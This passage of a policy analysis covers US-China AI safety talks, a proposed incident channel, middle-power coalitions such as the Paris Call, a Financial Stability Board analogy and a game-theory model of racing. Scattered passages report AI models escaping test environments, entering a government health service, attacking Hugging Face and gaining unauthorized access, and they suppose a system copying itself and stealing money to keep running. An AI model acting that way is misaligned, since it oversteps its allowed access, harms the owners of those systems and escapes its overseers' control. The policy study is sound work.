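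In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. It created no inspections or legal duty, but it was clear about which decision it covered.

### From Beijing to New York

In spring 2026, the Trump administration considered new talks that might cover unexpected behavior by models, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by groups outside any government, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*. Bessent led the American preparations, and a Chinese vice finance minister, Liao Min, joined discussions about setting up a channel. Trump visited Beijing in May, and China's foreign ministry said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S.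 agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The first round of AI talks took place in New York in September, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it, according to Chinese state television. Bessent called the meeting on trade and AI "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). The spokesman for China's commerce ministry mentioned tariffs, a trade council and an investment council, but about AI he said only that the two sides had held their first dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

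The advantage of holding AI talks within trade talks is that senior officials with access to both presidents already meet there. The disadvantage is that AI safety becomes one agenda item alongside tariffs and farm purchases, and a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI talks to exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models, and to concentrate on shared technical risks such as cyberattacks, misuse for weapons and unreliable systems. Export controls will be hard to keep out of talks led by trade negotiators.

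### What the two governments agreed in Washington

The two governments published separate accounts of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House late on 25 September and Beijing the next day. The texts are nearly identical on AI, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text refers instead to an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".

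"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both countries had agreed to use it, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but Beijing didn't use it in its own text. The choice may be only a matter of taste, but researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than any human. If officials ever read the term that way, an "SI incident" would be much rarer than an "AI incident".

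The texts also differ on timing. The White House said the next exchange would happen "by November 2026", and Beijing said "in November 2026".

The leaders also agreed on military communication, and China's foreign ministry said the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, although an incident involving a military AI system could concern both. On 28 September, Beijing called the AI dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

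### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two sides expected to tell each other what works best when they test advanced models ahead of release, and how to make sure that people stay in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but warned that Americans should have "no illusions" about their differences with China.

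The part about testing matters most for sharing best practices. An exchange of the kind Bessent described would give Chinese officials some of the knowledge that the network of AI safety institutes shares without them. But Bessent said only that he expected this exchange, and did not commit to it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) presents the sharing of test methods as settled in its summary of the plan.

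China had not publicly confirmed this agenda by 17 November. Its own summary did not list testing before release or human authority over important decisions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Exchanging test methods would not require any new rule, so he could support it without changing his mind.

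At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that such an exchange might include tests for loss of control, ways to test models that behave differently once they recognize a test, and sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to contain a model while it runs. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he thought exchanges like these could improve safety without binding either side. Sandboxes look especially suitable because both countries need better ones. The German Marshall Fund reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Moonshot all acted outside the intended limits of training or tests in 2026.

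### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. The main American account of what they agreed on AI comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the official readout that China published through Xinhua, its state news agency.

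| Subject | American statements | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" or "SI" | "Artificial intelligence", except when reporting Trump's words |
| Human control | Both presidents agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions | Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control |
| Military use of AI | Bessent called the agreement very important | Not mentioned |
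| Shared risk | Bessent said the American lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models | Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI's security risks |
| Further cooperation | Bessent said competition would not affect the military agreement | Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence |
| Regulation | Trump warned that it could hamper innovation | Not mentioned |
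| Incident channel | Not mentioned in the report of Bessent's interview | Not mentioned |
| Next round of the dialogue | Not mentioned in the report of Bessent's interview | Not mentioned |

The two accounts are compatible, but they differ on what was agreed. The readout presents human control of AI as Xi's view of what both countries should do, while Bessent said the two presidents reached an agreement on military decisions. Xi may have agreed to this in the meeting but left it out of the short readout, which also had to cover trade and Taiwan. Or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into something more specific. Omissions from the American account are weaker evidence, because an interviewer chose the questions.

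BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The Chinese readout contains no similar phrase, so the report is weak evidence of a separate deal. According to the report, Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a definition.

Bessent's wording also changed as he spoke. He began with the principle that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. The difference would matter for warships in both navies, which carry guns that can shoot down an incoming missile automatically because a sailor would often react too slowly. A rule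 about any military decision would forbid this automatic fire, but a rule about major operations would not. Under the narrowest version, a general could approve an attack and then let a thousand drones choose their own targets.

The word "involved" is vague too. It could mean that a person makes the decision, or only that a person has seen the plan. The Pentagon's existing policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so the United States could probably accept a loose version without changing its practices. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

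Bessent's version covers far more weapons than the Lima statement, but only one government has described it publicly and its limits are unclear. The agreement would be worth considerably more if Beijing repeated the wording in its own text.

### Whether the November round took place

No public source appears to confirm that the dialogue's promised November round took place. EconoTimes reported that as of 17 November, two days before the presidents met, the governments had announced no separate date for it. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so officials may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange they promised. Or officials may have met privately. But neither the Chinese readout nor the report of Bessent's interview describes a round of the dialogue or an exchange of test methods.

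A missed month would not prove much, since governments often delay talks. NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) notes that Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could announce a date there. Still, Kyle Chan of Brookings had set modest goals in October for the November meeting. He hoped it would turn the talks into a structured, continuing dialogue and give the two sides a way to discuss fast-moving incidents that cross borders, and he thought both were feasible. By early December there was little public sign of either.

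### One alert, worked through

Suppose that an American company is training AI agents, and they escape from their test environment and enter a server that belongs to a provincial health authority in China. They read some internal statistics but no patient records. Something similar has already happened in Australia. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of a government health statistics service there in June 2026. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual records.

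Bessent said either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. The governments have not said publicly whether "serious" refers to damage or to loss of control. The health server incident may not qualify under the first meaning, because the agents have broken nothing, but it should qualify under the second, because the company didn't intend any of this and may not be able to stop it. A low threshold could produce so many alerts about minor escapes that officials might start to ignore them. With a high threshold, Beijing may not be alerted until the agents have moved on to a hospital.

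Washington also has to find out about an incident before it can warn anyone. California's law gives developers up to 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, which is far too slow. Much of the federal government's access to frontier companies rests on voluntary agreements. If a company's engineers spend two days working out what happened, the official channel, however good, cannot help during that time.

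Reporting an incident would be harder still if criminals in another country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American bank. Beijing could call this a crime by foreigners, while Washington could call it an incident involving a Chinese model. A developer such as Moonshot could not see what the criminals did with their copy, so China might have nothing to report.

Nobody has said publicly who would staff either end of the channel. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, but they are poor choices to receive an urgent technical warning. A computer emergency team would know what to do with a list of infected machines but could not assure the military that no attack was under way. A warning probably needs to reach both senior officials and technical responders.

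A crisis line also fails if one side doesn't answer. During the Chinese balloon incident in 2023, the American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*. The line worked, but Beijing chose not to use it at a politically awkward moment. An escaped American model in a Chinese government network would also be politically awkward.

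By the time Washington's warning arrives, Chinese defenders may already have seen an intrusion from American addresses. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argues that the countries lack a common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted by AI Safety in China warns of the same mistake. Washington would say that the intrusion was an accident, but a government that had attacked on purpose could say the same, so Beijing would want evidence.

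Sharing that evidence might be risky. To remove the agents, Chinese engineers would need to know which machines the agents had used and how they got in. If the agents got in through an unknown flaw in common software, the details would help China's defenders, but also its hackers. American intelligence agencies might want to keep the flaw secret for their own use. The public texts do not require the sender to share details or shut the model down, nor do they require the receiver to acknowledge the message or hold off on retaliation.

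Officials could answer many of these questions without a treaty. Chan proposes "selective sharing", which would start with limited information about incidents, including cases already in the news, and expand from there. The Australian case would suit an early meeting because each side could say whether it would have expected a warning without revealing anything secret. The Tsinghua scholar suggests joint or parallel exercises based on imagined incidents. Officials would quickly discover practical problems this way, such as a Chinese contact number that goes unanswered after six because the ministry has closed.

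### What an agreement without enforcement is worth

Supporters of the talks think it already matters that both governments have admitted they share a risk. Trump agreed to a channel with China even though he has said that whoever wins AI wins. Chan stresses that Chinese officials need a "green light from the top" before they can discuss the subject, and Xi has now given one. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability more durable than personal diplomacy alone could. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating, although the September summit produced no major breakthrough.

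Chinese specialists also see room for practical work. CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University, considers misuse by groups outside government the most promising place to start, particularly cyberattacks and biological weapons. Bessent named much the same aim in May. Both governments can accept this aim, probably because neither would have to give up a weapon or slow a company to work on it.

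Critics can point out that these agreements are unenforceable, since no public text sets a penalty for failing to send an alert or for letting AI start a military operation. Earlier arrangements between the two countries also give little reason for confidence. China suspended several military, law enforcement and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. During Xi's previous state visit, in 2015, he and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, but American officials later accused China of breaking that promise.

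*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) recommends a standing dialogue modeled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren think such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. China called off the maritime talks, among others, in 2022, but they resumed in 2024. An AI dialogue might also survive a crisis, but it could be unavailable during the crisis, when the two countries would need it most.

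The lack of enforcement is a bigger problem for some promises than for others. A government whose runaway model is visibly damaging the other country has a selfish reason to send a warning, because it wants to avoid retaliation for an attack it did not order. It has much less reason to report an escape that nobody has noticed. The promise about military decisions is weaker still, because outsiders watching a missile launch cannot tell whether a person approved it.

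James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, does not think arms control is a suitable model at this stage. He told the Brookings audience that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations, and he recommended working on standards, principles and guidelines instead. His recommendation is close to the administration's own position and fairly describes what the two governments could achieve soon, but it would not reassure someone who thinks dangerous models are only a year or two away.

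A bilateral channel also does little for other countries. When OpenAI's model entered the Australian system, it affected a country outside the bilateral talks. Australia would have ways to ask what happened, because it has close intelligence ties with Washington and belongs to the network of AI safety institutes. Most countries have neither, and under the plan as the two governments have described it, they would learn of a dangerous incident only if Washington, Beijing or the company decided to tell them.

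## A coalition begun by middle powers

Middle powers, meaning states with real influence but no AI industry on the scale of the United States' or China's, have begun to organize without waiting for those two countries. In autumn 2026 Norway and Finland led about thirty governments in calling for oversight of frontier AI, and France persuaded OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to sign a declaration in Paris. Neither text is binding, and the United States and China have not joined either one.

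### Why these governments don't want to wait

An alert channel between the United States and China would do little for Norway or Canada. Norwegian hospitals and Canadian banks run much the same software as American ones, so a model that can break into one can probably break into the others. But neither country has a leading developer whose work its own regulators could inspect. Nichols (2026) notes in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that rogue AI agents have already tried to hack governments as well as businesses, sometimes successfully.

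Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compares AI companies to arms makers. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three defense companies had said they were losing control of what they produced. The comparison is fair about the danger but overstates Norway's power. A government can cancel an arms maker's orders or refuse it an export license, but Norway has no such power over an AI company in San Francisco.

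These leaders also doubt that Washington will act soon. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that they see the United States as reluctant to confront the risks of a technology that drives its stock market. The Wall Street Journal article is based on conversations with the leaders and their aides. Støre said he heard Trump saying that only beating China mattered.

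### The September call

Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, asking him to join a plan for regulating AI, and within ten minutes Carney replied, "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, Carney discussed AI with France's president, Emmanuel Macron, on Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland. Macron's government was pressing the UN Security Council to take up the subject.

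On 21 September Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a two-page paper, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and access for independent evaluators. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

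The paper does not specify the thresholds. It directs its demand for mandatory testing at companies, although only a law can make a test mandatory, and the leaders did not promise to pass one. In the accompanying announcement, President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Støre said the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them, but the call sets no limit on that pace.

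Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at first. The signatories included Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Türkiye and Kazakhstan, although the Wall Street Journal described the effort as a club of Western leaders. Some signatories, such as Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, would not qualify for a coalition of democracies. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 2 November, about 30 countries had signed and Norway was asking the EU to concentrate on concrete results, according to *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (Teraz.sk, 2026).

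Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, called the proposal for an international institution an excellent first step. In *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), he also asked for binding oversight and more public money for hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China. A middle power could fund research on such hardware without anyone's permission.

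### The Financial Stability Board as a model

Zeff and colleagues report that Carney wants a worldwide body for "technology stability" to help set norms and limits for AI. Little else about it is public. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018 while running the Bank of Canada and then the Bank of England.

The G20 created the FSB in April 2009, during the financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and market regulators from 24 countries and territories and the EU, along with institutions such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF). China and the United States both belong. The FSB decides by consensus, and its charter creates no legal obligations. Members promise to adopt agreed standards at home and to let other members review how well they have done so.

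One of the main standards from Carney's time, set in 2015, dealt with banks so large that governments felt forced to rescue them. It requires the biggest banks to hold enough shares and special debt to absorb their own losses, equal to at least 16% of their risk-weighted assets from 2019 and 18% from 2022. The FSB could not order any bank to comply, but the American central bank wrote the standard into its own rules in 2016, and China's regulators issued their version in 2021. China had accepted the standard partly because it gave banks based in emerging markets, which at the time meant Chinese banks, six extra years to comply.

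In a peer review, officials from other members send a country's regulators a questionnaire, ask them about their answers and draft a report, which the FSB publishes after its members have discussed it. A bad review embarrasses the country but does not lead to a fine. China's 2015 review covered subjects including its supervision of lending outside ordinary banks.

Even a mature standard can fail in a crisis. When Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan to make investors bear the losses, but instead arranged a takeover by UBS with public support.

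### How far the design carries over to AI

A technology stability body that wanted every developer to test frontier models for hacking ability before release would first need the right governments to agree. Carney's body would begin without the countries where the leading models are made. The FSB, by contrast, grew out of a forum that the G7 founded in 1999, so the United States, home to many of the world's largest banks, belonged from the start. If the new body copied the FSB's membership exactly, Norway would not be a member, because it takes part in the FSB only through a regional group.

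The members would then have to agree on what to measure. Accountants know how to check a bank's capital ratio, even though banks and regulators argue about how to weigh risks. AI testers are far from having a measure they can check as reliably. When three institutes in the network of AI safety institutes ran the same reading test on the same model, its scores ranged from 73 to 83.

Applying the rule at home would be harder still. A bank supervisor can usually demand a bank's records, restrict its business and, in the worst case, close it. The American and British AI institutes, by contrast, test models with the developers' consent. The EU's AI Office has legal powers, so it could put the new standard into practice, while its American counterpart could only recommend it.

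Peer review would transfer best to AI, because the reviewers examine the regulator rather than the company. Canadian and Kenyan officials could ask how Britain chooses its hacking tests and what happens after a bad result, without seeing any model weights. China has already accepted this kind of scrutiny of its financial regulators, which is a modest reason to think it might do so for AI. The reviewers would learn much less in a country that has no AI regulator.

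Two further differences weaken the analogy. The loss-absorbing standard took about two years to negotiate and several more to take effect, while a Chinese model can match an American one within a few months. A hacking test also measures an ability that intelligence agencies may want, whereas a bank's shortage of capital doesn't give foreign governments a weapon.

### Who signed the Paris Call, and what they promised

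The next step was a meeting Macron hosted on 9 November, at the opening of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people joined by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists those six plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

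Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, appears only on the Canadian list, which the government was still updating. The texts also differ by one word, because the Dutch version lists verification among the areas that need immediate results and the Canadian version does not. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists it too. The difference concerns one of the hardest parts of any agreement, though the Canadian page may simply be an earlier draft.

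| Who promises | What they promise | What limits the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, researchers and developers | A common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, with non-sensitive findings in a standard format and a public repository | No deadline, and no definition of "non-sensitive" |
| Governments, researchers and developers | Information sharing and early warning, including timely reports of serious cyber and loss-of-control incidents | They will only explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help |
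| Developers | Disclosure of a model's capabilities, limitations and known risks | No minimum level of detail |
| Developers | Support for independent evaluation | Only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |
| Developers | Ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use | Only for operations within the developer's control |
| Governments | Confidential channels for whistleblowers | No common rules on how the channels work |
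| Governments | Recognition that laws should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | No promise to pass such a law |

The shutdown promise is the most useful one for developers to keep because it covers unreleased models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came from an OpenAI evaluation, and OpenAI and Hugging Face have both now signed. But the promise cannot cover an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. The developers only "acknowledge" the danger of abliteration, a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

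The wording on independent evaluation is weaker than in September, when Støre and Stubb wanted mandatory testing. A company that signed in Paris can probably comply by continuing its current practices. The signatories do commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized, but this adds little for a developer in the United States, where federal testing is voluntary, unless the federal government sets stricter standards.

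*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the text also contains no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA says it is too weak. The Seoul commitments of 2024 went further on risk limits, because companies agreed to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. Google, Meta and China's Zhipu signed in Seoul but not in Paris.

The governments that did not sign matter as much. Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China or India. Germany and Singapore had backed the September call but appear on neither Paris list. Macron wrote afterward that the meeting had obtained commitments from everyone, which is hard to reconcile with the list of signatories. Nichols adds that nobody has yet explained how anyone would enforce the commitments.

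### Carney in Shenzhen

Carney discussed the subject with Xi Jinping in China the following week, on 17 November, two days before Xi met Trump in the same city. Canada said in its readout that the two leaders would strengthen cooperation on global AI governance, but named no coordinating body or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*. Canada and China also renewed a currency-swap arrangement around this time, so both governments had other reasons to sound friendly.

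The next day Carney told the Asia-Pacific summit that the lack of global governance was "an enormous risk", and named the economy, biosecurity, democracy and human dignity among the things at stake. Agence France-Presse reported that he proposed starting by developing ways to monitor AI and sharing lessons from incidents. Its report did not include details of who would organize the work or how countries would take part.

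Both ideas suit rivals fairly well because neither requires a country to slow its companies down. The FSB and the IMF already do something similar in finance by briefing ministers in confidence on unlikely but severe dangers. Lessons are also easier to share than urgent alerts. After an OpenAI model entered an Australian health statistics service in June, for example, Australian officials could have fixed the vulnerability and then told Canadian and Chinese hospitals how the model got in, leaving out anything sensitive. This might have helped prevent a similar intrusion.

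Carney has now discussed AI with almost every possible partner, and at the Évian lunch in June he reportedly accepted American leadership of a coalition. A government that cannot set the rules alone has good reason to keep talking to all of them, even if this may look inconsistent.

### What leverage they have

Middle powers can close their markets. The EU has about 450 million people, and under the AI Act the Commission can restrict a general-purpose model or fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Companies can respond by withholding models, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some Llama models out of Europe over regulatory uncertainty. A sales ban also has much less effect on what a developer does with a model internally.

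They also make things that every chip factory needs. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, recommends specializing in one part of the AI supply chain to gain more control. The Netherlands is the obvious example because ASML makes its chip-printing machines there, with mirrors from the German company Zeiss. In theory, the Dutch and German governments could demand safety testing in return for machines. But the machines also contain American technology, and the US government used its influence over the Dutch government to keep the most advanced ones out of China. The Dutch government would find it much harder to put the same pressure on the United States. Neither the September call nor the Paris Call mentions chips.

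AI talent gives middle powers less leverage than it might seem to. Google DeepMind is based in London, and Bengio works in Montreal, but a government cannot order researchers to leave an American employer. Britain could pass a law covering work done at DeepMind's London offices, though Google could move some of that work to California.

Testing is probably the middle powers' best asset, because other governments want help with it. On 12 November Norway signed a letter of intent with Britain under which AI Norway, a hub inside the country's digitalization agency, would seek closer cooperation with Britain's AISI on testing models, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026). The letter is nonbinding, and the two governments plan a more specific memorandum. Norway would get expertise that it would struggle to build alone, and Britain would get another partner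 for common standards. AISI cannot give Norway its access to unreleased models, because that access depends on the developers.

The usual answer to middle powers' limited size is to pool what they have. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that Britain and Canada both lack scale and should combine expertise, resources and standards. Governments could also pool their purchasing. If thirty of them agreed to buy only models that independent evaluators had tested, a developer that wanted their business would have a commercial reason to let evaluators test its models, and no parliament would need to ratify the agreement.

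### Whether they can bind the leading developers

None of this lets Norway or Canada stop a training run in California or Hangzhou. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a text that they can withdraw from at any time, and Google and the leading Chinese developers have not signed it. If a coalition aims to limit how powerful models become, middle powers cannot achieve that by themselves.

The middle powers do not form a single bloc either. Japan and Britain signed both the Paris Call and the American-led San Francisco Declaration on safeguarding sensitive AI technology, and Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the declaration and the September call, according to the list of signatories in Combs. Countries can belong to both groups, but those that rely on American chips will hesitate to offend Washington. Brookings reports that in June the EU joined Pax Silica, the supply-chain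 initiative behind the declaration, after France initially opposed it. Brookings thinks middle powers drift toward American-led groups partly because they have not built a complementary framework of their own.

Chatham House (2026) was more pessimistic in March, when it judged that the political economy of AI made global coordination "close to impossible". It advised states and companies to prepare for an AI-driven crisis and for the cooperation that might become possible afterward. On that view, the middle powers' work could be useful later even if the great powers ignore it for now. The G20 created the FSB in 2009 by expanding and strengthening a forum that the G7 had founded ten years earlier. A common definition of a serious incident, a tested format for reports and a group of officials who know each other would provide a similar starting point after an AI disaster.

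Some of this preparation is already scheduled for 2027. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation that year, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Britain takes over the G20 presidency the same year, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement. The G20 includes both the United States and China and could create an AI counterpart to the FSB. But it works by consensus, and in February Kratsios repeated the US rejection of global AI governance.

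## Whether an AI shock would harm every major power

The usual argument for bringing rivals into one coalition is that an AI disaster would harm them all, giving each a selfish reason to help prevent it. Global Times' *GT Voice* (2026), a Chinese editorial, calls the risks "inherently shared by all humanity" and cooperation imperative. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

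The argument needs four premises:

1. A shock would cross borders.
2. Each major power would lose more from it than it could gain by racing ahead or from its rival's losses.
3. Joint action would make a shock less likely or less damaging.
4. Leaders can see this and act on it.

Good evidence shows that shocks cross borders. The claim about gains and losses has much weaker support, and most of the argument depends on that claim.

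### How a shock would spread

Rival countries run a lot of the same software. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm, built with a hacking tool stolen from America's National Security Agency, locked computers in British hospitals, Chinese universities and Chinese petrol stations within days. The US government blamed North Korea. But software failures don't affect every country equally. When the American security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update in July 2024, it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights across the United States. Chinese airlines and banks mostly kept working because few of them used CrowdStrike.

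AI makes old weaknesses easier to exploit. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, point out that Chrome gets frequent updates, while power grids and water systems can run for years with known flaws. An attacker with a capable model needs to find only one of these flaws.

Countries also use some of the same AI models. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) reports that Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from a small minority in February to a majority in September. Chinese models also account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). A hidden weakness in a popular Chinese model could therefore cause problems for American companies.

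Finance connects the two countries as well. In November 2023 a ransomware attack on the New York brokerage of ICBC, China's largest bank, disrupted trading in US government bonds and left the brokerage temporarily owing an American bank $9 billion. Both countries' financial systems coped, but an attacker using AI might hit many such firms at once. Supply chain disruption would harm the two countries less equally. A computer virus briefly stopped several of TSMC's chip factories in 2018. A longer stoppage today would hurt American AI companies badly, but Chinese ones would lose less because export controls already keep them from getting most of TSMC's best AI chips.

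Biological misuse probably comes closest to threatening everyone equally, because an infectious disease spreads between people regardless of what software their country uses. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could supply the expertise such a group lacks, and report that some models without safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests. Making a working weapon takes much more than doing well on a test, but people are trying to misuse models for biology, according to an Anthropic report described by Chen (2026) in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*.

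Loss of control became a practical concern in July 2026, when several AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and two independent research firms published reports on the incident in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The attack fell far short of a national disaster, but it hit a platform that both American and Chinese developers use to distribute models. Stan notes that the investigators used a Chinese model to study what the American models had done. In September Anthropic also disclosed four cases in which its own models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests.

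A more capable system might copy itself into data centers in many countries and steal money to keep itself running, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe. China's internet filters might slow it down but would be a poor defense against a system good at hacking.

Even a shock that struck only one country could also hurt its rival. AI-assisted attacks may be hard to trace, and a government that wrongly blamed its rival for a blackout might retaliate.

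### A game between two powers

Suppose the chance of a shock is 10% if both powers restrain themselves, 20% if one races and 30% if both race. Each power loses L points if a shock occurs. A power that races alone gains 15 points of economic or military advantage, and the other loses 15. If both race, neither gains an advantage.

A power's expected result is its advantage minus the product of L and the chance of a shock. If L is 100, a power that races alone can expect 15 − 20 = −5, and the other can expect −15 − 20 = −35. In the tables, the American result comes first in each pair.

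| L = 100 | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains itself | −10, −10 | −35, −5 |
| US races | −5, −35 | −30, −30 |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does. If China holds back, racing leaves the United States with −5 instead of −10, and if China races, with −30 instead of −35. China faces the same choice, so both race and each ends up with −30, although each would have had −10 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

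| L = 200 | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains itself | −20, −20 | −55, −25 |
| US races | −25, −55 | −60, −60 |

With the more damaging shock, each power does better by holding back, whatever its rival does (−20 rather than −25 in one case, −55 rather than −60 in the other), so each holds back even without an agreement.

The switch comes at L = 150. Racing always has two effects: it improves a power's position by 15 points, either by putting it ahead or by stopping its rival from getting ahead, and it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a shock, an expected loss of 0.10 × L. The gain and the loss are equal when L is the advantage divided by the added risk, or 15 ÷ 0.10 = 150.

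For any L above zero, both powers do better if both hold back than if both race, because the chance of a shock is 10% instead of 30%. If L is below 150, however, they race anyway. Both governments could therefore believe that a shock would hurt them and still need a binding agreement to stop racing. Nobody knows the real value of L or how much risk racing adds.

### When the rival's choice matters

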